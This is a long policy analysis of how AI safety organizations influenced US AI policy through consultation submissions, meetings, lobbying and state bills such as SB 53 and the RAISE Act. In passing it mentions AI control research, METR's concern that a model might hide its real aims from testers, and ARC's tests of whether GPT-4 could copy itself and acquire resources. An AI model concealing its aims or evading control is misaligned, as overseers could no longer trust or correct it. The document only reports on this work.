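| Licensing | Export controls on the riskiest models, with no exception for open ones | Future of Life Institute | Release decisions left to developers, with support for open models | Contradicted |

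The adopted requests are all for work by government agencies, and none requires AI companies to do anything before training or releasing a model. The administration could grant them without changing its view of regulation, and officials who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree to fund research on it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted any developer of the most capable models to show that its safeguards against biological and other weapons worked before getting a government contract. The plan also sets a condition for federal contracts, but it requires a developer's language models to be free of "top-down ideological bias", and AI safety organizations had not made that requirement a priority.

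None of the six made a general license for frontier models a main request. The Future of Life Institute came closest by proposing that chips in large clusters shut down if they stop receiving regular signals from an authorized server or detect that they have left an approved area. A company could still train a model without asking permission for it, but the government could in effect switch off the hardware. METR wanted the government to prepare rules on reporting training runs and on outside oversight, but to introduce them only if circumstances warranted.

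The plan also matches some requests that are not in the table. The Future of Life Institute asked the Labor Department to track how many jobs AI might replace, and the plan includes a research hub on AI and work. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted stronger screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might use to build a pathogen. The plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their customers, and calls for enforcement rather than voluntary promises. This is one of the few places where the plan is tougher than existing policy, though the duty falls on laboratories and their suppliers, not on AI developers.

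A list of matches can also become outdated within months. IAPS asked BIS to extend export controls to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits on sales to China. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, shortly before the plan came out. A researcher measuring preference attainment would have recorded a success in May and a failure in August. IAPS and Americans for Responsible Innovation had also wanted to keep a revised version of Biden's AI diffusion rule, which set limits on chip exports country by country. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

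### A new vocabulary

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety asked the NTIA for certification of frontier developers. In 2025 its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, grouped its requests under nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. It recommended more domestic chip production, secure supplies of drones, and offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from dangerous AI projects. It still wanted developers to report to the government, but now presented this as part of deterring strategic competitors. Its published summary does not mention certification.

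Some of this reflects a change of mind, not just a change of audience. The Action Fund based its submission on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, had published that month with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang. The paper made the same case to readers outside the administration.

The Future of Life Institute changed its language more than its demands. In its 2023 open letter, it said governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not quickly pause. In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024) responded to a group of senators' plan for AI legislation under headings such as "Liability" and "Compute Security and Export Controls". By 2025 it was again asking for a moratorium, now under the heading "Protect the presidency from power loss to an out-of-control AI".

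The rest of the Future of Life Institute submission is equally tailored to its readers. It mentions early funding from Elon Musk, then a prominent adviser to Trump, and proposes that the White House Faith Office help advise on AI. It describes Hendrycks as an adviser to Musk's company xAI and to Scale AI, without mentioning the Center for AI Safety. Its author, Jason Van Beek, had worked for 20 years for John Thune, the Senate majority leader.

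IAPS made smaller adjustments. Its 2024 submission to BIS had focused on involving outsiders. In March 2025, while the administration was cutting federal staff, it stressed focused expertise "rather than headcount". It also proposed an "AI Center of Excellence", which the government could create by restructuring or replacing the US AI Safety Institute. Officials could then keep the institute's work without a name they associated with Biden.

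This was close to the advice Covarrubias had given on the Effective Altruism Forum in February, though not everyone took it. The Center for AI Policy quoted the White House's hope for "a brighter future", said the country was not on a path to one, and warned that a loss of control could kill millions of people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, told officials plainly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. MIRI added in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that its recommendations would be useful whatever the reader thought of that risk.

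Tailored wording does not seem to have been enough to get a large request adopted. The Future of Life Institute wrote the most tailored submission of the six and had the most requests contradicted, because it asked for a moratorium from an administration opposed to regulation. IAPS did better by requesting tasks that agencies could add to existing programs. The plainer wording of earlier years might have done even worse, but the size of the request probably mattered more than the wording.

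The new vocabulary may also have affected what the groups got. The plan justifies interpretability research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. METR worried instead that a system might hide its real aims from the people testing it. A research program could make a military system more predictable without testing for concealment. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS made a related criticism, that the plan's focus on racing China downplays the danger from AI systems outside any human's control.

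### How well the matches hold up

The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, so the government was already evaluating frontier models before it asked for comments on the plan. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the institute would survive. In June the Commerce Department kept it, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a narrower mission focused on security. The plan came out seven weeks later and built on that decision. It mentions CAISI 17 times, according to IAPS.

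AI safety organizations wanted the institute to survive, and so did many others. In its submission, Anthropic asked the government to keep the institute and build up national security testing. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, wanted federal bodies to drive the science of evaluation and set authoritative benchmarks. IFP found that support for a strong hub of AI experts, such as the institute, was a recurring theme among the 605 recommendations on risk. Officials would have received this request from people they had reason to listen to even if every AI safety organization had stayed silent.

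The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* gives interpretability, control and robustness a heading of their own. "AI control" refers to methods, developed by safety researchers, for keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Few people outside technical AI research used the term at the time, which suggests that somebody involved in the drafting knew the safety researchers' work.

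The idea of paying for such research was less distinctive. The government's notice had listed explainability, DARPA had run a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and IFP's analysis lists DARPA funding for more robust and explainable models as a common request. In April 2025, after the docket closed, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published a widely read essay arguing that interpretability was urgent. An official could have picked up the subject from any of these. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, judged the plan's three interpretability actions likely to be useful for the security of frontier AI, but that judgment doesn't address where the actions came from.

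In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation that the plan included several proposals the organization had "shared" with the administration, including research on interpretability and control. But the organization never used the word "interpretability" in its submission. It asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute and for breakthroughs in AI reliability, which is a related but broader goal. The organization may have raised interpretability with officials in some other way, or MacKenzie may have considered the reliability request close enough.

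*Incident response.* The plan would have the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could warn each other about threats. Industries such as finance already have such centers. IAPS had asked for something similar, but between the government and AI developers, modeled on existing energy and cybersecurity programs. The plan also ties its recommendation on vulnerabilities to an executive order on cybersecurity that Trump signed in June. It omits IAPS's most distinctive proposal on incident response, a council of experts that the White House could convene quickly when a new threat appeared.

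Chip location is the best candidate for real influence, because a match on such a specific request is much better evidence than a match on "evaluations". The method estimates where a chip is from how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip that answers quickly must be close by. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described the method for IAPS in April 2024, and Aarne later called their work the first full report on the idea. In 2025 IAPS asked for a study of its feasibility, and the plan told agencies to explore it.

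Even so, the submission may not have been the deciding factor. By the time the plan appeared, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had also asked for location checks, and members of both parties in Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act to require them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, had published a 2024 report on related chip features that Aarne co-wrote. CNAS also responded to the request, in a submission by Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025). Depp worked in CNAS's own AI Safety and Stability Project, so the categories of defense think tank and AI safety organization overlap. IAPS probably did help spread the idea, but through research it had published a year before the docket opened. Officials could have learned of the idea from the report or the bill without reading the submission.

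### "Privately"

IAPS's announcement, *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, listed six areas where the plan included priorities from the organization's submission "and other research". One was building high-security data centers for defense and intelligence work. IAPS called this "something we've talked a lot about privately" and said a public report was coming.

In a related request, its submission asked NIST for standards to protect model weights at the two highest security levels in a scheme devised by the think tank RAND. The plan also called for dedicated data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies, which the submission had not proposed. These centers were to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which resembles the purpose of RAND's top level.

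The match has at least four possible explanations. Officials may have extended the idea in the submission, heard about data centers from IAPS in conversation, taken the idea from RAND, or started from the obvious military need. IAPS did not say whom it had spoken to, so the conversations may not have been with the people who wrote the plan. When an organization both files submissions and meets officials, a match between the documents cannot show whether the submission or the meetings worked.

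An organization that talks to officials regularly can also learn what they are considering and ask for it. The match then looks like influence, even though the idea came from the officials. There's no evidence that IAPS did this, but a docket wouldn't show it if it had.

### Did industry write the plan?

When the plan came out, more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and civil rights groups backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and accused the administration of letting technology and oil lobbyists write the rules. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, published shortly before the plan's release, Future of Life Institute policy director Brakel criticized the major AI companies' lobbying in Washington and called on them to make it match their public statements about safety.

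The docket gives this view some support. IFP found that frontier developers focused on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation. The plan's three parts cover innovation (starting with removing regulations), infrastructure, and diplomacy and exports. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws, and the plan would steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed that measure unless the federal government first introduced adequate safeguards.

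The administration had revoked Biden's AI order and announced its opposition to regulation before any company filed a submission. If agreement between a submission and the plan is weak evidence that an AI safety organization had influence, it is also weak evidence that OpenAI did. Companies may well have persuaded Trump's circle earlier, during the campaign or the transition, but we can't tell from this docket.

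The companies did not get everything they wanted, either. OpenAI and Google wanted the government to protect their freedom to train on copyrighted material, which the plan does not address. Nvidia has publicly objected to building controls into its chips that others could use to track or disable them. The plan's proposals to watch for smuggled chips and restrict more chipmaking components also went against the commercial interests of some American suppliers. These proposals look more like the priorities of officials worried about China, whom several AI safety organizations had decided to address. Just Security lists Anthropic, CNAS, CSET and the Business Roundtable among the respondents, and the plan has so many recommendations that organizations this different could each find something they had asked for.

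### What the government carried out

The plan's items were only instructions to agencies, often without funding. In July 2025, Jenny Marron of IAPS pointed out that the three executive orders released with the plan all concerned promoting American AI, and none addressed the plan's security recommendations. She doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets would manage to carry out the whole plan.

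Later events partly support her view. Evaluation progressed further than the other items AI safety organizations had requested. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found them less capable and less secure than American models, and more likely to repeat Chinese government narratives. The evaluation carried out the plan's recommendation to study Chinese models, but it did less for AI safety organizations, whose main concern is what the most capable models can do, wherever they come from.

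Location checks on chips stayed largely voluntary. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had asked the White House for mandatory checks in its submission. It published two articles supporting the Chip Security Act that autumn and winter and formally endorsed the bill in March 2026, a year after the submission. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, which IAPS had wanted to restrict.

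On the items with public results, the government acted faster on the deregulatory measures it had wanted in January 2025 than on what AI safety organizations had added. OSTP opened its consultation on burdensome federal rules within about two months of the plan's release. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on ideological bias in the models that agencies buy, and Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It is less clear how much progress agencies had made by late 2026 on DARPA's interpretability program or the center for sharing threat information.

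### Later federal requests

AI safety organizations kept responding to government requests for input. In the spring of 2025 the government asked what should go into its next strategic plan for AI research, and IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* recommended ways to support innovation while keeping the country's technological lead. In July the AI Action Plan instructed the drafters of that strategy to prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. Because the drafters had this instruction, even a close match between the final strategy and IAPS's submission would be weak evidence that the submission persuaded them. IAPS's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project RFI* addressed a Senate initiative to speed up research.

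OSTP's September 2025 consultation was less promising for AI safety organizations because it asked which federal regulations held back the development or use of AI. A respondent could argue that clearer testing standards would help companies adopt AI, but a request for a new duty on developers would not have answered the question.

CAISI's January 2026 request for information on AI agent security suited AI safety organizations better, because the risks it covered included misaligned models. The request also followed from security work that the plan had assigned to CAISI. CAISI later reported agreement among respondents, but it was too broad to trace to AI safety organizations in particular.

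## What participants say about credibility and access

People who write a submission sometimes know whether an official read it and then called them, which we can't learn from a match between two documents. A few have described what their work achieved, but mostly on their own websites or while asking for money, so their claims need checking wherever a public record exists.

### What the organizations claim

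The boldest claims are about changing what a government did. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a nonprofit, says on its *Our Work* page that the top recommendations of its 2023 and 2024 white papers "were adopted", but doesn't say there what they were or who adopted them. Canada set aside C$50 million for an AI safety institute in its April 2024 budget, opened the institute that November, and appointed its first minister for AI in May 2025. AIGS Canada may have any of these in mind. But Britain and the United States had both announced safety institutes in November 2023, so Canada could have been following its allies. AIGS Canada also published the white papers on its own initiative, so even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show that a consultation submission worked.

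AIGS Canada also sent a parliamentary committee a detailed brief proposing amendments to the AI and Data Act, part of a 2022 bill. The bill never passed, so there is no final law to compare with the brief.

A former employee who wrote reports for the Center for AI Policy gives a more specific account in a retrospective, *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*. The center ceased most of its operations in June 2025 for lack of money. According to the former employee, congressional offices accepted the center's edits to three draft bills. The edits expanded the powers of a safety office, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and gave new authority to agencies able to use it. Outsiders can't easily check this because the former employee doesn't name the bills, and offices rarely publish the drafts they circulate before introducing a bill.

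Another of the center's claims is based on similar wording. The center endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., who had pledged to prioritize AI safety, and he later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments. The former employee says the wording of his letter echoed the center's questionnaire for candidates. If the phrasing was unusual, that is fairly good evidence that someone in Kean's office had used the questionnaire, though a letter doesn't oblige anyone to act.

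The center also counted more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, most of them in the second. Federal lobbying reports list the issues lobbyists raised and the parts of government they contacted, but not individual meetings, so no official record could confirm the number. Even an exact count would measure only effort and access, because an organization can have hundreds of meetings without changing a vote.

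Invitations are better evidence of standing, because officials have to choose whom to invite. AIGS Canada says federal agencies "regularly" invite its expert feedback, citing consultations on a voluntary code of conduct and on an AI strategy for the public service. The second was also open to the public, so an invitation to it is weaker evidence. *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, a former employee's account, makes a stronger claim. It says several congressional offices "specifically and proactively" invited the center to propose AI safety measures for defense and general spending bills, and that the center sent fifteen proposals. It doesn't say whether Congress adopted any of them.

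The evidence on reputation is mixed. The center endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. The House science committee linked to the center's endorsements of several bills. Anyone can check these citations, and they suggest that the offices thought the center's name would help. But an office that asks for an endorsement has already decided to support the bill.

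The center's largest claim about reputation is that it helped change how the press saw groups linked to effective altruism, the movement behind the forum where Lucchese had asked for submissions. The former employee said journalists went from treating these groups as a billionaires' pet project to casting them as "the heroes who are looking out for the public interest". A reviewer of the retrospective suggested instead that reporters had first seen these groups as the dominant force in AI policy, then turned their criticism on the industry once it became clear that companies had more power. The former employee found this explanation fairly convincing.

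None of these successes depended on a submission to an agency. The former employee mentions the center's response on the AI Action Plan and its "many" other submissions only in a list of projects that the retrospective doesn't describe. This is partly because the center existed mainly to persuade Congress, but the former employee was looking for achievements to report and didn't count the submissions among them.

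### Why these accounts need discounting

Organizations have to show results to get funding, and the pressure is greatest when they are about to run out of money. In an appeal warning that the center would close without new funding within 30 days, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it had been doing "extremely important work" and doing it well. He may have believed this, but he could hardly have told donors that he was unsure whether the meetings had achieved anything.

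The former employee was more candid once the center had closed, writing that "we don't really know" what impact it had. The retrospective also lists the center's mistakes: it hired too quickly, some employees didn't suit their jobs, it lacked technical expertise, and two founding team members left early. But the former employee was still trying to persuade readers to fund similar work, and offered to find an adviser for anyone considering a gift of $100,000 or more.

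Organizations seldom publish accounts of failure like this while they are still operating. Announcing that a ministry had ignored five of its submissions would embarrass a group and annoy the ministry. Public accounts therefore probably overrepresent successes, so we can't estimate a success rate by counting them.

Politeness creates another bias. An expert at a technical research organization told interviewers in 2024 that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, because refusing would look like a snub. An official who feels obliged to take a meeting will probably also call the visitor's paper useful. The organization may then report in good faith that officials welcomed its advice.

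Self-reports can also understate influence. An official who borrowed a paragraph from an advocacy group may not want the group to say so, and a group that hopes to be useful again will keep quiet. According to *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, some funders also say they may leave grants for political advocacy off their public lists. Public claims are therefore unreliable in both directions, although the incentive to exaggerate is probably stronger for a group that is short of money.

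### Which came first, the submission or the access

If submissions earn access, they should come before the meetings, appointments or testimony. METR's history fits that order, but its earlier testing work seems to explain its access better. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the team that became METR, then part of ARC, tested for OpenAI whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. ARC answered the NTIA's consultation that June. In September the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, announced the team as one of its partners. In February 2024 METR joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, a body of more than 200 organizations formed to help develop guidelines and tests.

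ARC tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before it sent its submission to the NTIA, and both official roles came after that. A British official looking for people who could test frontier models in 2023 had few to choose from, and the GPT-4 test would have been a better reason to call ARC than the submission. The NTIA didn't publish the report citing ARC until March 2024, so the citation can't explain either role. Membership in the consortium was also not very exclusive, since the US government had publicly invited any organization with relevant expertise to apply.

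AIGS Canada's case is closer to what supporters of submissions hope for, which is that a submission leads to access. It sent a written brief on the AI bill to the parliamentary committee, and the committee also invited it to testify. The brief may have led to the invitation, but committee members usually propose witnesses themselves, and by then they could also have known of AIGS Canada from its white papers and press appearances. AIGS Canada testified, but the bill later failed.

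The Center for AI Policy's access to Congress mostly came before its consultation submissions or developed separately from them. It was already meeting congressional staff when it submitted comments to BIS on compute reporting in the autumn of 2024. Its submissions went to agencies and the White House, while the invitations it received in 2025 came from congressional offices. A congressional staff member might have read the BIS submission, but the meetings are a much simpler explanation for the invitations.

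In all three cases, the organization had more to offer than its submission, such as test results, a policy plan or people who kept visiting. The submission may have helped by giving an official a short, formal document to pass to colleagues. It could also have made officials aware of the organization's earlier work, which may help explain the self-citation that Tran and colleagues found in AI dockets.

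### What policy experts say about influence

Outside researchers have studied companies' influence on AI policy more closely than nonprofits'. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked how companies might achieve regulatory capture, meaning policy that serves an industry at the public's expense. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staff member; five academics and other researchers; six people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation; and four people at European and British think tanks. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

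The interviewers showed each expert a table of channels for influencing policy, asked what was missing, and then asked which channels mattered most at the time. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently. The counts below record which of the listed channels experts considered important. They do not measure how well any channel works. The last column is a judgment about AI safety organizations, which the team did not study.

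| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do, according to the experts | Could an AI safety organization do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warn that rules would lose the race with China, or offer their own safety policies as the standard | Yes, by proposing tests and definitions early |
| Advocacy | 13 | Hold dinners, private meetings and panels | Yes, on a much smaller scale |
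| Influence through academia | 10 | Fund laboratories and supply computing power | Partly, since its funders also pay for research |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about models and publicize flattering examples | Only a little, since it has few secrets to withhold |
| Status | 7 | Present the people who build AI as the only real experts | Yes, if it has respected technical staff |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Pay for sponsored content and co-host events | Partly, through interviews and commentary |
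| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more material than they can assess | Unlikely, because it has too few staff |

The experts' examples of advocacy are social events, meetings and panels, not written submissions. The one expert who discussed submissions in this part of the study did so when describing information overload, noting that many companies had commented on a risk management framework written by NIST. Among the remedies, interviewees supported notice-and-comment procedures because they could give individuals and civil society groups more access to policymaking. That makes sense if companies already get meetings, since submitting comments is more useful to groups that can't.

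The finding on information probably applies to a group like METR, though less strongly. Officials depend on companies for facts about frontier models, and an independent group that has tested those models can be a second source. But the group usually needs a company's permission to test a model before release. Wei and colleagues warn that auditors may not be independent enough, and may come to share the outlook of an industry whose events they attend. So an evaluator's credibility with officials can depend on staying on good terms with the companies it evaluates.

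Participants in seven interviews mentioned the influence that comes from technical expertise or social standing. One expert said that company leaders dismiss critics outside the industry as out of date and claim that people who really understand AI aren't afraid of it. An AI safety organization with well-known machine learning researchers can answer that claim more easily than one staffed by lawyers. But some elected officials want to be seen with famous chief executives, and even such an organization can't match that glamour.

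One expert attributed a company's prominence in policy debates largely to a sociable executive with many contacts, and personal relationships could help nonprofits too. Governments also often defer to what looks like a consensus across an industry, but nonprofits would not have this advantage because no coalition of them can claim to speak for the companies that would have to comply.

The sample was small and not random, and the interviews predate the second Trump administration. The team also says that other interest groups may exert influence differently from companies. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy, but two years later *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) described the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law.

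### The argument over research and advocacy

People who share the same concerns about the danger from AI disagree about whether their movement should write less and lobby more. Former staff of the Center for AI Policy have argued most forcefully for lobbying. Green-Lowe estimated that a typical congressional staff member covering several issues has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Someone with so little time won't look for a research paper, so somebody has to visit the office and explain it. Most governance research is also too abstract to put directly into a bill.

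Supporters of advocacy have a similar doubt about submissions. The agency employee who files a submission may have no say over the decision, and the organization may never find out who else read the submission. Still, the employee has to look at it long enough to file it, which is more attention than a paper on a website is sure to get.

Their main evidence that the movement has the balance wrong is a set of rough counts. Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance employs about three researchers for every advocate, and the former employee thought five to one was more realistic. The former employee also argued in *The Center for AI Policy has shut down* that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, based on published grants and the opinion of someone familiar with the funders, whose best guess was 2.5 percent. With total spending of about $800 million a year, that would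 be about $20 million for direct advocacy.

The estimate is very loose. The former employee was 90 percent confident that the share lay between 1 and 15 percent, and put total spending between $400 million and $2 billion. Combining the extremes gives a range of $4 million to $300 million for advocacy. Within governance, a ratio of three or five researchers to one advocate would make advocates 25 or 17 percent of the staff. The 3 percent spending figure makes advocacy look far more neglected, largely because it compares advocacy with all AI safety work, including technical research on the models themselves.

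Neither figure shows that another advocate would achieve more than another researcher. Many jobs also combine research and advocacy. The former employee acknowledges that RAND and CSET coordinate some of their research with policymakers, and a GovAI researcher who spends a week on a submission would still count as a researcher.

Others think that governments mainly lack technical knowledge. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical research and talent that AI governance needs, calls for targeted research to make current regulatory proposals work and for closer collaboration between researchers and policymakers. A rule that requires evaluations will achieve little if nobody knows how to do them well. The best example for this view is the NTIA's report, which gave more space to ARC's argument about stolen model parameters than to most respondents' demands. Former EPA regulators' stated preference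 for data and technical recommendations also supports this view.

The center's failure also gives this side some support. Several people familiar with funding told the former employee that the center had trouble raising money mainly because of its own shortcomings, including gaps in technical expertise, and not because funders opposed advocacy. Other advocacy groups did raise money. Americans for Responsible Innovation received large grants from Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety work, and *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* describes a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute to Encode. But Encode and four other groups on that list were still looking for funding.

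Funders also worry that bad advocacy does more harm than bad research, because a clumsy campaign can make AI safety look like one party's cause or lock in a poor law, while a weak paper wastes the author's time. The former employee accepts this risk but argues that AI will become a political issue anyway, and that the center reduced the danger by working with both parties. Some funders fear that one group's meetings use up time that officials would have given to a better group. The former employee doubts this, because a legislator who attends one event on AI safety may become more interested and go to others. Representative Bill Foster attended more such events after speaking at one of the center's, though he may have been interested already.

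Technical credibility has a drawback that its advocates tend to overlook. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared opposing them on those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An organization that turns every question into one about test design may win officials' respect but still lose the argument, because the companies have more data. It may also shut out groups whose objections aren't technical.

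The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. An agency drafting guidance on evaluations has staff who can use a detailed technical submission, and it has usually asked for one. A congressional office with half an hour a year for AI needs a short explanation and probably a draft bill. The evidence for technical credibility comes mostly from agencies, and the evidence for advocacy comes mostly from Congress. A grant for research and submissions therefore makes more sense when an agency already has the power to act than when a measure, such as licensing, would need a new law.

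## Comparison with direct lobbying

An agency can only grant requests that fall within its legal powers, so AI safety organizations that want new duties for companies also lobby legislators. They have had their clearest results at the state level. At the federal level, they have hired lobbying firms, met officials and sent open letters, but by late 2026 there was still no binding federal law on frontier models.

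### What each side spends

Between July and September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, gives a total of about $7.5 million for the same quarter. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition from the tax code and the other two use the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. That makes the companies hard to compare with each other, but it doesn't explain why the same filings would produce two totals. The lower total is safer to use because anyone can check the sum.

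Anthropic and OpenAI are catching up with older technology companies in lobbying spending. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending by 11 large technology companies and their trade associations between January and June.

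The safety organizations' figures are smaller and cover different periods. Most of the figures below come from Legis1 and from Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* and *Encode AI Corporation* pages, which compile the official disclosures. The last comes from a filing by Allegiance Strategies (2026), which lobbied for the American Security Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity.

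| Organization | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | July to September 2026 | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $1.53 million |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | April 2024 to early 2026 | $2.81 million |
| Center for AI Policy | 2024 to mid-2025 | $531,720 |
| Future of Life Institute | All filings to March 2026 | About $450,000 |
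| Encode AI | Three filings | $90,000 |
| American Security Fund | April to June 2026 | $30,000 |

Americans for Responsible Innovation has spent the most of these nonprofits, at roughly $350,000 to $400,000 a quarter. Anthropic alone spent more than five times that in the third quarter of 2026. Open Philanthropy's political arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, filed two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter. But no subject is listed in either report, as Legis1 points out, so the lobbying may not have been about AI.

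Lobbying filings give topics but not positions, and even the topics can be misleading. In 2026, Allegiance Strategies still listed several bills from 2023 that had expired when that Congress ended. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also cautions that spending alone can't show that anyone changed a decision.

Federal filings also cover work in the states only partly, and they leave out work abroad. The Future of Life Institute reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. That one-year amount is about equal to the total spending reported in all its US filings.

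The largest omission is election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors have given over $180 million to super PACs and similar political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't give directly to candidates. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

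Steinhauser was exaggerating. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PAC spending up to November 6 came to $44.4 million for groups that favor more regulation and $27.9 million for the industry's side. Some of the pro-regulation money also comes from an AI developer, Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards. Steinhauser's complaint fits the lobbying figures better, though Anthropic is also among the biggest spenders on lobbying and doesn't oppose all regulation.

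### The four demands in state legislatures

In California, an outside organization can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and then campaigning for it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI legislation.

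The early version of California's SB 1047 came close to licensing. It would have created a Frontier Model Division in state government and required developers to certify to it, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. In August 2024 lawmakers removed the division and the perjury penalty, and they limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

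Encode and Economic Security California Action tried again with SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group. Wiener first introduced a narrow bill, mainly to protect whistleblowers, and added duties for developers after the governor's expert group published its California report. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and its main duties took effect in January 2026.

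New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. Encode and other safety organizations supported the bill, which assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies lobbied against that version, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the text much closer to California's. The amendments removed the ban and reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

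| Demand | SB 1047 as the legislature passed it | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | No license, but a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Evaluations | Safety testing and yearly independent audits | Developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report on each new model | Similar to SB 53 |
| Compute reporting | Owners of clusters identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model | None | None |
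| Incident disclosure | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |

Incident disclosure survived in all three, but neither licensing nor compute reporting survived in any that became law. Evaluation survived as a duty to publish. California requires large developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish, but it doesn't require them to let outsiders check the results. It can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

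These are still stronger results than any consultation submission has produced. Companies have to obey SB 53, and the sponsors are on record as pushing for its main provisions from the start. Other factors also contributed, since Wiener had his own interest in the subject and the governor wanted a bill he could sign after his veto. But the bill's text and amendments are public, so a researcher can see where it moved away from what the sponsors wanted, whereas it was hard to tell from the NTIA's footnotes whether the organizations had any influence.

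Safety organizations took the same demands to other states. They lobbied for SB 315 in Illinois in 2026, and Encode and the Secure AI Project have pushed bills in Republican-led states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* attacked that effort by citing the backgrounds of people involved, including the seven years the Secure AI Project's leader, Nick Beckstead, spent at Open Philanthropy. Groups that only answer consultations seldom draw such coverage.

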